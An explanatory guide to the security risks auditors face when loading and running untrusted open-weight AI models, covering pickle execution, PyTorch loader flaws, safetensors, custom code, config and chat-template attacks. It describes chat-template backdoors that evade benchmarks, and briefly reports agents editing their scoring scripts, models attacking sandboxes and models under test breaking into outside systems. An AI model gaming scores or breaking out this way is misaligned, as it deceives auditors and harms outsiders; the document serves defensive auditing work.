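# How an audited AI model can compromise the audit: loading, running and inspecting untrusted models

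## What an audit receives and what can compromise it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that makes it, by people outside that company. The auditors want to know what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether the developer's claims about it are true. They always process the model's outputs, and often its files, with their own software. A file can run code when a program opens it, a command from the model can reach a machine outside the test, and an answer can mislead the program that grades it.

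*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for formal auditing of the leading developers, defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing some property of a model or its developer, and verification as confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing went into training. People commonly use "audit" for much lighter testing too. That broader sense is enough for questions of security, because a hostile file does the same damage to a week of informal testing as to a formal audit.

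Governments run some of these audits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Independent evaluators include METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend), and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. A good result from any of these organisations does not certify that a model is safe. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot, and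 the science as too young for confident assurances of safety.

### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's access determines what they can examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. Some evaluators get no access before release and test the public product like any customer. With black-box access, they can query the model before release and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each piece of text it produced, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), and lets evaluators change them.

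Evaluators have good reasons to want the deeper levels of access. They can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) made the same case two years earlier and also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, data, documentation and internal findings behind the model.

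An evaluator can study a model's activations without loading any of its files if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers some white-box tools through an API, an interface that the evaluator reaches over the network. The opposite arrangement is common with open-weight models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Someone who downloads such a model only to ask it questions is doing black-box testing, but has all of the developer's files on their own machine. Exposure depends on where the files go and where the model runs, so the depth of the analysis is a poor guide to it.

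CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both arrangements. CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CAISI downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (a model hub), and ran them on its own cloud servers.

Most writing on secure access focuses on risks to the developer. Hurel and colleagues catalogue risks such as theft of the model and logins that still work after the contract ends. These mainly concern what could happen to the developer's property once an evaluator has access to it, and the study leaves out open models. Brundage and colleagues also concentrate on models whose weights stay private. The risk to the auditor is greatest with open models, which these frameworks largely do not cover.

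### The computing underneath

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model is called inference: a program reads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, and combines the two in a long series of multiplications to produce the next piece of text. A model under audit therefore always runs inside ordinary software, and flaws in that software can affect the audit.

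Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and each program's access to files, memory and the network, so anyone who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the computer, with its own folders and list of running programs. The US standards agency, NIST (2017), describes this as a form of operating system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and has its own kernel, while a program called the hypervisor shares out the real hardware. Hostile code that takes control of the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to escape.

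A sandbox is an isolated environment, built from containers or virtual machines, in which evaluators let a model's commands run. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that in Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, inference happens elsewhere and a program outside the sandbox sends the model's commands in. A sandbox of this kind gives no protection against a model file that runs code while it loads, because the file is loaded outside the sandbox.

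### One audit from download to report

Imagine a small evaluator with a rented server and an interest in a newly released open-weight model. The developer's repository on a model hub holds five kinds of artifact:

- weights in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects
- custom Python code, which defines a new architecture
- a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers
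- a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens
- a chat template, which arranges the turns of a conversation into the single string that the model takes in

The evaluator plans to run agent tests and then an interpretability study, which uses the model's activations to try to work out what it is doing. The audit is invented, but the repository's contents are ordinary. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release includes the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model.

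A download program copies the model's files from the hub to the evaluator's disk. It should do nothing else, but that isn't guaranteed. The files' history is uncertain, and several people may have had the chance to alter them.

During loading, a library reads the configuration and imports the custom Python code, and a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch deserializes the stored weights, turning them back into objects in memory. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish data-based formats, which describe a model, from code-based formats such as pickle, which store program objects directly. Opening a code-based file can run instructions with all the permissions of the person who opened it. Digregorio and colleagues also found that a data-based format does not guarantee safe loading. In the invented repository,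 the two obvious places for hostile code are the pickle file and the Python files.

When the model runs, an inference program applies the template and the tokenizer to each prompt and computes a reply. Malicious files that loaded without any sign of trouble can still act during inference or further training, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). Agent tests add a second source of untrusted material, the model's replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agents as able to plan, carry out tasks in several steps and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a test, a program called the runner makes this possible. It passes the task to the model, searches the reply for a command, sends the command into the sandbox and returns the output to the model. Text from the audited model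 therefore enters the runner at every turn, and AISI names attacks on Inspect's own Python code by this route as a possible future risk.

The scorer then receives the transcript (the record of what the model wrote and did) and sometimes the files that the agent left behind. In a "capture the flag" task, the agent must find a hidden string, and a few lines of code can check whether it did. For open-ended answers, AISI uses language models as graders, with marking guides written by experts and calibration against human scores. These graders are more exposed to manipulative text than a simple string check is, because their input includes the audited model's prose.

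For the interpretability study, a researcher loads the model again, perhaps on a different machine with different safeguards, and attaches tools to record and analyze its activations. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier used to detect signs of a concept such as honesty in the activations. The custom code also computes these activations, so the researcher's evidence about the model comes from a program that the developer wrote.

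An audit can still be compromised at the report stage, because people open transcripts in browsers and log viewers and put figures into spreadsheets and charts. The conclusion then goes to readers who saw none of this. Brundage and colleagues want findings to come with explicit assumptions and conditions of validity. For example, CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment names the numerical precision of the weights that CAISI ran and records that CAISI reproduced two of the developer's benchmark results to rule out errors in its own set-up.

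A small evaluator will probably assemble much of this chain itself. When AISI released a guide to its own infrastructure, it said that every team attempting serious evaluation does much of the supporting work from scratch and rarely documents it.

### Where the trouble comes from

One source is a third party who tampered with the files. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating machine-learning files, assumes that an attacker may tamper with a file in transit to or from the hub, in the user's storage, or at the hub. An attacker can also publish a malicious model directly, and may have no interest in the audit. The attacks in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* target the computer that runs the model and do not change the model's predictions.

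A developer who wants a good result can influence an audit without a break-in. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which the same company competes on speed and market position and also judges whether its own system is too risky to release. An audit at the highest of their four assurance levels would rule out material deception by the developer. They consider that level not yet feasible, so today's audits still rely partly on the developer's honesty.

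It is also hard to separate a developer's help from its influence on the results. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. This was not improper, because the prompt only set out a format for the answer and CAISI disclosed it. But a few lines of the developer's text still raised the published scores, and a chat template can put the developer's text into every prompt without anyone choosing to add it.

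The remaining source is the model itself, which can overstep while pursuing its task without anyone intending it to. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning work, the agent may propose changes to any file in its workspace, including the script that computes its score. An agent told to raise its score can therefore either improve its work or edit the script. When AISI released its sandboxing tools, it gave accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern and said it was also researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes.

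A defence against one of these can be useless against another. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises staff to verify the publisher and compare checksums, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. These checks catch a tamperer, but a self-serving developer's genuine file passes them, and an agent can overstep just as easily when all its files are authentic. Oxford also advises treating weights as untrusted code, which applies to more of these cases because it does not depend on who made the file.

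### What can go wrong for whom

Damage to the evaluator's systems is the most familiar harm. Code that runs while a model loads can read anything the user loading it can read, which on a research server may include passwords, cloud keys and the results of other tests. Some evaluators work for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues worry that these evaluators might accidentally pass one company's knowledge to another. An intruder on such an evaluator's server could also steal secrets from all of those developers.

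An audit result can be false because of a break-in, since code that controls the server can rewrite the scores, but it can also be false when no system has been compromised. A false result can hide a dangerous capability or report one the model lacks. *RewardHackingAgents* detects false scores by computing a second, trusted score with reference code and comparing it with the reported one. Auditors seldom have such a reference for a new model's true ability, because that is what the audit is supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues hope that companies, government agencies and insurers will rely on shared audits instead of testing for themselves, in which case a false result would mislead all of them.

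An audit can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in it. An agent with a network connection can send commands to a stranger's computer as easily as to a practice target. In cases that Anthropic began to disclose in July 2026, models under test broke into real outside systems. Such a break-in may leave the evaluator's own machines undamaged, so an evaluator who watches only those machines can miss it.

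## How loading a pickle file can run code, and how to load weights safely

The evaluator in the invented audit now has a weight file in pickle format. A pickle file is a short program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. Python's documentation warns that the format is not secure and tells users to unpickle only data they trust. An auditor can't follow that advice, because they have no reason yet to trust the model under audit.

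### What happens when Python opens a pickle file

Python's pickle module saves an object as a series of instructions called opcodes. To load the object, an interpreter carries out the opcodes in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list where it adds and removes items only at the top.

Take a dictionary with a single entry, which records that a model has 12 layers. Apart from some bookkeeping, loading it takes five steps:

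1. EMPTY_DICT puts an empty dictionary on the stack.
2. The next instruction puts the text "layers" on top of it.
3. Another puts the number 12 on top of that.
4. SETITEM removes the number and the text, and stores them as an entry in the dictionary underneath.
5. STOP ends the program, and the interpreter returns the dictionary.

The interpreter built this dictionary entirely from the file's contents, without calling any outside function. Most objects in machine learning are more complex. PyTorch keeps a model's weights in a "state dict", a table that pairs the name of each array with its numbers. The table is an ordered dictionary, a type from Python's `collections` module. Pickle has no instruction for building one directly, so the file gives the names of the module and the type instead. One instruction imports the type and puts it on the stack, another adds an empty set of arguments,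 and a third, REDUCE, calls the type with those arguments to create the dictionary. Further instructions fill it in.

Loading this harmless table therefore already involves importing something by name and calling it. Library authors can also choose which function pickle calls for their own types. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an array type whose authors register a function that reads weights from a separate file. Pickle stores that function's name and arguments, and the interpreter calls the function during loading. This flexibility lets pickle store almost any Python object, which is much of the reason it became popular.

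An ordinary pickle interpreter will call any function the file names, as long as Python can find it on the machine, without checking whether the call is related to rebuilding a model. Someone who writes a pickle file by hand can therefore name a function that deletes files or opens a network connection. The interpreter calls that function during loading, before an auditor can inspect the finished object.

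The risk comes from the pickle instructions, not the model's numbers. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives by default since version 1.6. A small file in the archive, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle instructions, while the arrays' raw numbers are usually in separate files beside it. Safer ways of loading weights either limit what the instructions can do or get rid of them.

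### How many models still use pickle

In the latest count, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Kellas and colleagues reported a much higher share, 44.9%, for March 2025. But they counted popular repositories of every age, and old repositories tend to keep their old files, so pickle's share did not necessarily fall from 45% to 9% in a year, though newly published models do seem to use it much less. Neither study covers the unpopular repositories that make up nearly all of Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

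Auditors can often avoid pickle files, especially with large language models. As of March 2025, repositories containing pickle files were downloaded about 2.1 billion times a month, and about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also held the weights in safetensors. In those cases an auditor can download only the safetensors copy. Kellas and colleagues found that developers of leading open language models had mostly moved to safer formats, but that people who adapted those models sometimes added a pickle file recording their training settings. Auditors rarely need that file to run the model.

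### PyTorch's restricted loader

For weights that exist only as pickle, the most widely available protection is the `weights_only` setting in PyTorch's loading function. It replaces the ordinary pickle interpreter with one that imports nothing while loading and calls only functions on a fixed allowlist. The list, in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, covers what a plain state dict needs, including ordered dictionaries, model parameters and PyTorch's functions for rebuilding arrays. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

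The setting has been the default since version 2.6. Mikayla Gawarecki announced the change to PyTorch users in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a case in which a ByteDance intern had put malicious code into model checkpoints, the files that record a model's state during training. Gawarecki also warned that files storing a whole model object, instead of just its state dict, would now fail to load. Files with certain other contents, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, load only after the user adds the relevant types to the allowlist.

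Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries avoid such refusals by turning the restriction off for their users. The language-processing library flair does this because its models need types that the restricted loader doesn't allow. An evaluator who calls flair's loading function may therefore wrongly believe that PyTorch's safe default applies.

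The evaluator can apply the restriction to every call to PyTorch's loading function, including calls inside other libraries, by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. A library like flair will then fail with an error instead of loading the file unsafely. The variable has no effect on code that calls Python's pickle module directly.

When the loader refuses a file, the error message explains how to turn the restriction off or add the missing type to the allowlist, and warns users to do either only if they trust the file's source. Most users can probably make that judgement about a colleague's checkpoint. But an auditor who turns the restriction off to load an untrusted model on an ordinary work machine removes the protection designed for such files.

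### Two flaws in the restricted loader

The restricted loader has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that researchers disclosed in April 2025. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands on the user's machine even with `weights_only` turned on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

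The restriction was still optional in the affected versions, so the flaw affected careful users who had turned it on. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had also relied on `weights_only` to fix a loading vulnerability. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* reproduces the later advisory that the fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch, so an up-to-date copy of vLLM could still be vulnerable if it ran on one of them.

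PyTorch's developers have since become more cautious in what they claim about the setting. The version 2.6 copy of PyTorch's *Security Policy* called restricted loading "secure to our knowledge" but noted that it had a larger attack surface than safetensors. In October 2025 they added a list of limitations to *Serialization semantics*. The restricted loader does not stop a file from exhausting the machine's resources, and it might let a file corrupt the program's memory. An unusual array can also load without trouble and then corrupt memory when other code uses it.

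Three months later, a second flaw of this kind became public. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how, in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt memory during restricted loading and potentially run code. Anyone who upgraded to 2.6.0 because of the first flaw and then stopped upgrading was exposed to the second. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable, and one of those packages is version 2.6.0.

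Restricted loading is still far safer than ordinary pickle, but two flaws in nine months are a good reason to use it only on a machine the evaluator could tolerate losing. The evaluator should also check the PyTorch version in the environment that opens the file, which may be an old container image rather than their usual machine.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains no instructions. Hugging Face describes three parts, in this order:

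- 8 bytes that give the length of the header
- the header, written in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position
- the raw bytes of the arrays

Suppose a file holds one array called "w", with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers. Each number takes 2 bytes, so the array takes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes. The header would be:

```
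{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}
```

That is 57 characters. The format allows spaces at the end of the header, so assume that the program writing the file added seven to bring it to 64 bytes. The whole file is then 84 bytes long:

| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8 to 71 | The header and its padding |
| 72 to 83 | The six numbers in the array |

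The two offsets, 0 and 12, count from the start of the data, so a loader adds the 72 bytes that come before the data to find the array in the file. The first offset marks where the array begins, and the second marks the byte just after it ends. The second row starts three numbers in, at offset 6, which is byte 78 of the file. If the file also held an array of four 32-bit numbers, that array would take 16 bytes, with offsets 12 and 28.

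This layout makes errors easy to detect, because a loader can check that each array's size matches its offsets and reject the file if any array fails the check. For example, Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows part of the header for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One entry describes an array of 768 32-bit numbers, which should take 3,072 bytes, and its offsets are 3,072 apart.

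A safetensors file can't specify a function to call, so loading one can't run code the way loading a pickle file can. It holds little besides arrays, so the evaluator has to get the model's architecture from somewhere else. If that means running the developer's own Python code, a safe weight file gives little protection. Converting weights to safetensors also doesn't change the model's behaviour, so any backdoor trained into them remains.

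The evaluator must also trust the library that reads the file, since a malicious header could exploit a bug in it. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, reviewed the safetensors library but cautioned that such reviews are time-limited and that its findings should not be treated as a complete list of flaws. Still, reading a list of positions is much simpler than interpreting a program, which leaves less room for mistakes.

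Some formats based on JSON are more complex than safetensors. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let attackers run code through loading tools advertised as secure. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning library whose files describe a model in JSON. The tools they tested restore a complete model, so they have to build whatever objects the file describes, whereas a safetensors loader only has to read arrays.

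### Allowlists for particular libraries

Many models need more than PyTorch's short allowlist permits but far less than everything Python can do. One answer is a separate allowlist for each library. Skops, a tool for sharing scikit-learn models, can list which types in a file are not trusted by default, and it refuses to load the file unless the user approves those types by name. The protection depends on the user's review, and a busy researcher can approve the whole list without reading it.

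Experts can write the lists instead, but they have to keep auditing the libraries as these change. In August 2025, Kellas and colleagues published PickleBall, which produces the lists automatically. The program that originally saved a model is rarely public, so PickleBall infers what a normal file contains from the source code of the model's library, on the assumption that a harmless file needs only the types and functions required to rebuild that library's objects.

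PickleBall reads the code without running it, starting from the type of model the evaluator expects to load. If the type has its own function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds that function to the allowlist and examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it adds the type itself to the allowlist, then examines the type's more specialised versions and the types of all the data stored inside it. It repeats this for each new type until none are left.

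PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. For the libraries in the study, the import list has between 767 and 1,816 entries, because the analysis includes anything that might be needed. The call list has only 61 to 64. Since attacks depend mainly on calling functions, the call list provides most of the protection.

When a file tries to import something that is not on the list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the object and raises an error only if something later uses the placeholder. This allows many harmless files to load even though they contain leftover training records, which aren't needed to run the model.

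Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted a benign model as a success if it loaded and then gave the same output on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 of the malicious ones. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the benign ones (62.3%). The difference came from a handful of libraries:

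| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (language) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

Most of the refusals had mundane causes. Many YOLO files refer to the same type by two names, and PickleBall recognised only one of them. One PyAnnote file used a type from an older version of the library. The two MeloTTS models loaded but, while running, opened another pickle file, which PickleBall blocked.

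Even if the 84 malicious files were a fair sample, a perfect score on them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't a fair sample, because existing scanners had found 82 of them and the researchers made the other two. All of them also worked by calling functions that don't belong in a model file. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do harm using only permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

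PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and typically added less than 2% to loading time. Setting it up can take more work, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. The evaluator also has to trust the library, because PickleBall uses the library's code as its standard for what is normal. That standard is much less useful if the audited developer also wrote the library.

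### What to do with the files that a loader refuses

Suppose an auditor has 100 benign pickle files, with the same mix of libraries as in this study. PickleBall would load about 80 of them, and PyTorch's restricted loader would load about 62. Each would refuse the rest, so a refusal is weak evidence that a file is malicious. If the batch also included one malicious file and PickleBall refused it, that file would be one of about 21 refused, and the others would be harmless.

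The easiest option is to get the same weights in another format, from the repository or the developer. If there isn't one, the auditor can search the library's source code for the functions and types that the loader rejected. Kellas and colleagues did this by hand for one flair model and concluded that the model was harmless, but they considered it too much work for every user to repeat for every model. If each rejected name turns out to have an ordinary purpose, the auditor can approve those names for that file only. A malware scanner can help decide which files to examine first, but a clean scan doesn't justify turning the restriction off.

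Excluding the refused files is safe for the auditor's computer but can distort the audit. In the PickleBall study, 44 of the 51 refused models were YOLO image models. A survey that left them out would have lost more than two-thirds of its YOLO models and based its conclusions about image recognition on the few that remained. An auditor who excludes files should say in the published report which ones and why.

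### Converting a file on a disposable machine

Some files load only with ordinary pickle. PyTorch's security policy says never to load an untrusted file this way. An evaluator who must load one despite this advice can limit any damage by doing so inside a container or virtual machine, which the same policy recommends for running untrusted models.

The evaluator opens the file once, on a machine that holds nothing of value, and keeps only the numbers. They set up a fresh virtual machine with no credentials on it, copy in the file and the software needed to open it, and disconnect the network. They then load the model, save its arrays as safetensors, copy out only the safetensors file and delete the machine. Qin and colleagues took a similar precaution in their survey. When they needed to find out whether a PyTorch file really used pickle, they tried to load it in an isolated container. A virtual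 machine is safer because a container shares its host's kernel.

Unlike a restricted loader, this method lets malicious code run. It relies entirely on isolation to leave that code with nothing to steal and no way out. Conversion keeps only the arrays, so if the model depended on custom objects, the evaluator needs code from elsewhere to rebuild them. Arrays that shared memory in the original file need special handling because safetensors does not record which arrays share data.

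The converted file also needs checking, because malicious code that ran during loading could have changed the weights before the evaluator saved them, or interfered with the program that saved them. The converted file might then be safe to open but not contain the model the developer published, which would make any audit of it worthless. Most original PyTorch files are ZIP archives that store the raw numbers separately from the pickle instructions. The evaluator can extract those numbers on a clean machine with an ordinary ZIP program, without running any pickle code, and compare them with the numbers in the converted file. If the conversion kept the same numerical precision, the bytes should match.

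## Configuration, templates and other files that can run code

The evaluator in the invented audit now has the weights as plain numbers. To run the model, they still need the repository's other four artifacts: the custom Python code, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. Any of these can lead to code running on the evaluator's machine, even when the weights are in safetensors. They also affect how the model behaves, so replacing one with a safer version can change the test result.

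### Custom model code

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has built-in code for many architectures, so a model that uses one of them needs only weights and data files. But a developer who invents a new component, such as a different way of representing token order, has to supply Python code for it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

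Transformers is supposed to run a model developer's Python files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. The files then run with all of the user's permissions. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions of this option and a similar one in PyTorch, and found that many users thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata. None of the five model hubs in the study fully isolates custom code during loading, so users have to isolate it themselves.

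In the same study, 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) contained custom code. The researchers identified these repositories by tags and file names, so the count may include some that don't need their Python files. Custom code is probably more common among the models auditors test, because those tend to be new, and new architectures are a major reason for shipping code.

If an established library has since added the architecture, the evaluator can use the library's version and leave the option off. If not, someone should read the developer's code before running it in isolation. They should look for anything a model doesn't need to do, such as opening network connections, starting other programs or reading files outside the repository. The evaluator should also pin the revision, which means setting the library to use one exact version of the repository. Otherwise, the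 library would download any changes the developer made to the code after the review.

Some leaderboards forbid `trust_remote_code`. This protects their operators, but it keeps out models with unusual architectures unless someone finds another way to load them.

### Software that ignores a refusal

Leaving the option off should stop a repository's code from running, but several widely used programs have failed to enforce that choice. vLLM, a program for running language models, has had three related flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes how a model's configuration could make vLLM fetch and run Python code. After the developers fixed that, OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reported another flaw that let repository code run while the server was starting.

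The most recent of the three became public in March 2026. Two of vLLM's own files, which support particular Nemotron and Kimi models, set `trust_remote_code` to true regardless of the user's setting. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in version 0.18.0. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that earlier fixes missed it because they covered different parts of the program.

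Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for diffusion models, which mostly generate images, has had similar trouble. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *Facehugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face diffusers*, reported several flaws that let a malicious repository run code despite the option. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, one Diffusers flaw arose because the library checked the user's choice when it downloaded a model, but not when it loaded the model's code, so a model already on disk could escape the check. An evaluator who sensibly downloaded the files and inspected them before loading the model could therefore have lost the protection. Version 0.38.0 fixes this flaw.

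A milder problem affected Transformers itself. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how the library saved one kind of Python file before asking for the user's consent. If the user refused, the code did not run, but it stayed in a cache and a later load might run it. In a reply that CERT/CC published, Hugging Face rated the severity as low and said that version 5.17.0, released in September 2026, fixed the problem.

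Updating the software fixes the known flaws. An evaluator who uses a built-in implementation can also delete the repository's Python files from the working copy, start with an empty cache and disconnect the network before loading the model. If a program then wrongly tries to run the developer's code, there will be none to run, and the program will probably stop with an error.

### Configuration that names functions

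Transformers passes the settings in a configuration file to a fixed set of classes (code for building objects), so the file can't choose what code runs. Some other libraries let the configuration file name the classes as well as their settings.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in 2025 that malicious metadata could make three libraries run code as soon as someone loaded a model. All three used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. An entry in a model's configuration might name a class for part of the model and give 12 as its number of layers. Hydra finds the class by name and calls it with that number. The libraries' developers apparently expected only the names of their own classes, but Hydra will call any function that Python can find, including built-in functions that run text as code.

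| Library | Publisher | Where the metadata could be | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | Configuration file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | `config.json` beside the weights | Update of 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the safetensors file itself | Update of June 2025 |

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this did not protect their users. A safetensors header can hold free text as well as the list of arrays. The safetensors library only reads that text, but FlexTok decoded it and passed it to Hydra.

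All three fixes use allowlists. NeMo's also looks up each name and checks what it refers to, because one function can have several names in Python. Hydra's developers took a weaker approach, a list of forbidden names. Unit 42 found that alternative names easily get around the list, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on it alone.

Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws as of December 2025. But the NeMo flaw had probably existed since 2020, and Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format by January 2026. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on the site, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra doesn't necessarily make a library vulnerable, but it gives evaluators a reason to open an unfamiliar model's configuration in a text editor before loading the model. They can skim numbers and ordinary settings,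 but should find out why any entry names a function, a Python file or another repository.

### Chat templates

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the system instruction "Answer briefly" and the question "What is 7 × 8?" The chat template puts markers around each message to show whose turn it is, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Developers usually write templates in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so applying a template means running a short program.

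Jinja has a restricted mode that blocks templates from accessing the rest of Python. SGLang, another program for serving models, did not use this mode in one of its functions. CERT/CC warned that a malicious template in a model file could therefore run Python code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* dates the disclosure to April 2026, gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

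The restricted mode protects the server, but a template can still change the model's answers by adding text to the prompt. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models without changing their weights. They added a few lines to each template so that a particular phrase in the user's message would insert a hidden instruction. When the phrase appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Their performance did not measurably change when the phrase was absent.

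An evaluator could run a long benchmark on such a model and see only normal scores. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the site's security scans did not flag them, because the scans check for malware and unsafe file formats, not for templates that insert instructions.

Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template line by line with the original publisher's version. Like a checksum, this comparison can't catch a hidden instruction in the developer's official version, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer has to read the template itself. Conditions that depend on who is speaking or whether the model has tools are normal, but one that checks for particular words in the user's message and then adds an instruction is suspicious. A skilled author could disguise such a condition, so an auditor who can't understand a template has reason to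 ask the developer to explain it.

### Programs that read GGUF files

GGUF is a format that stores a model's weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template in a single file. People mostly use it for quantized models, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Third parties make many of them, so an evaluator who chooses a GGUF copy may be testing a version that someone other than the developer has modified.

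A GGUF file needs no Python code to load, but the program that reads it can contain dangerous bugs. The best-known reader, llama.cpp, is written largely in C++, which allows a program to accidentally write outside the memory it has reserved. A common cause is integer overflow. For example, a program that stores sizes in one byte can only hold numbers up to 255. If it adds 200 and 100, the total wraps around to 44. The program then reserves 44 bytes, copies in 300, and overwrites the next 256 bytes of memory. An attacker can sometimes craft a file that uses such an error to run code.

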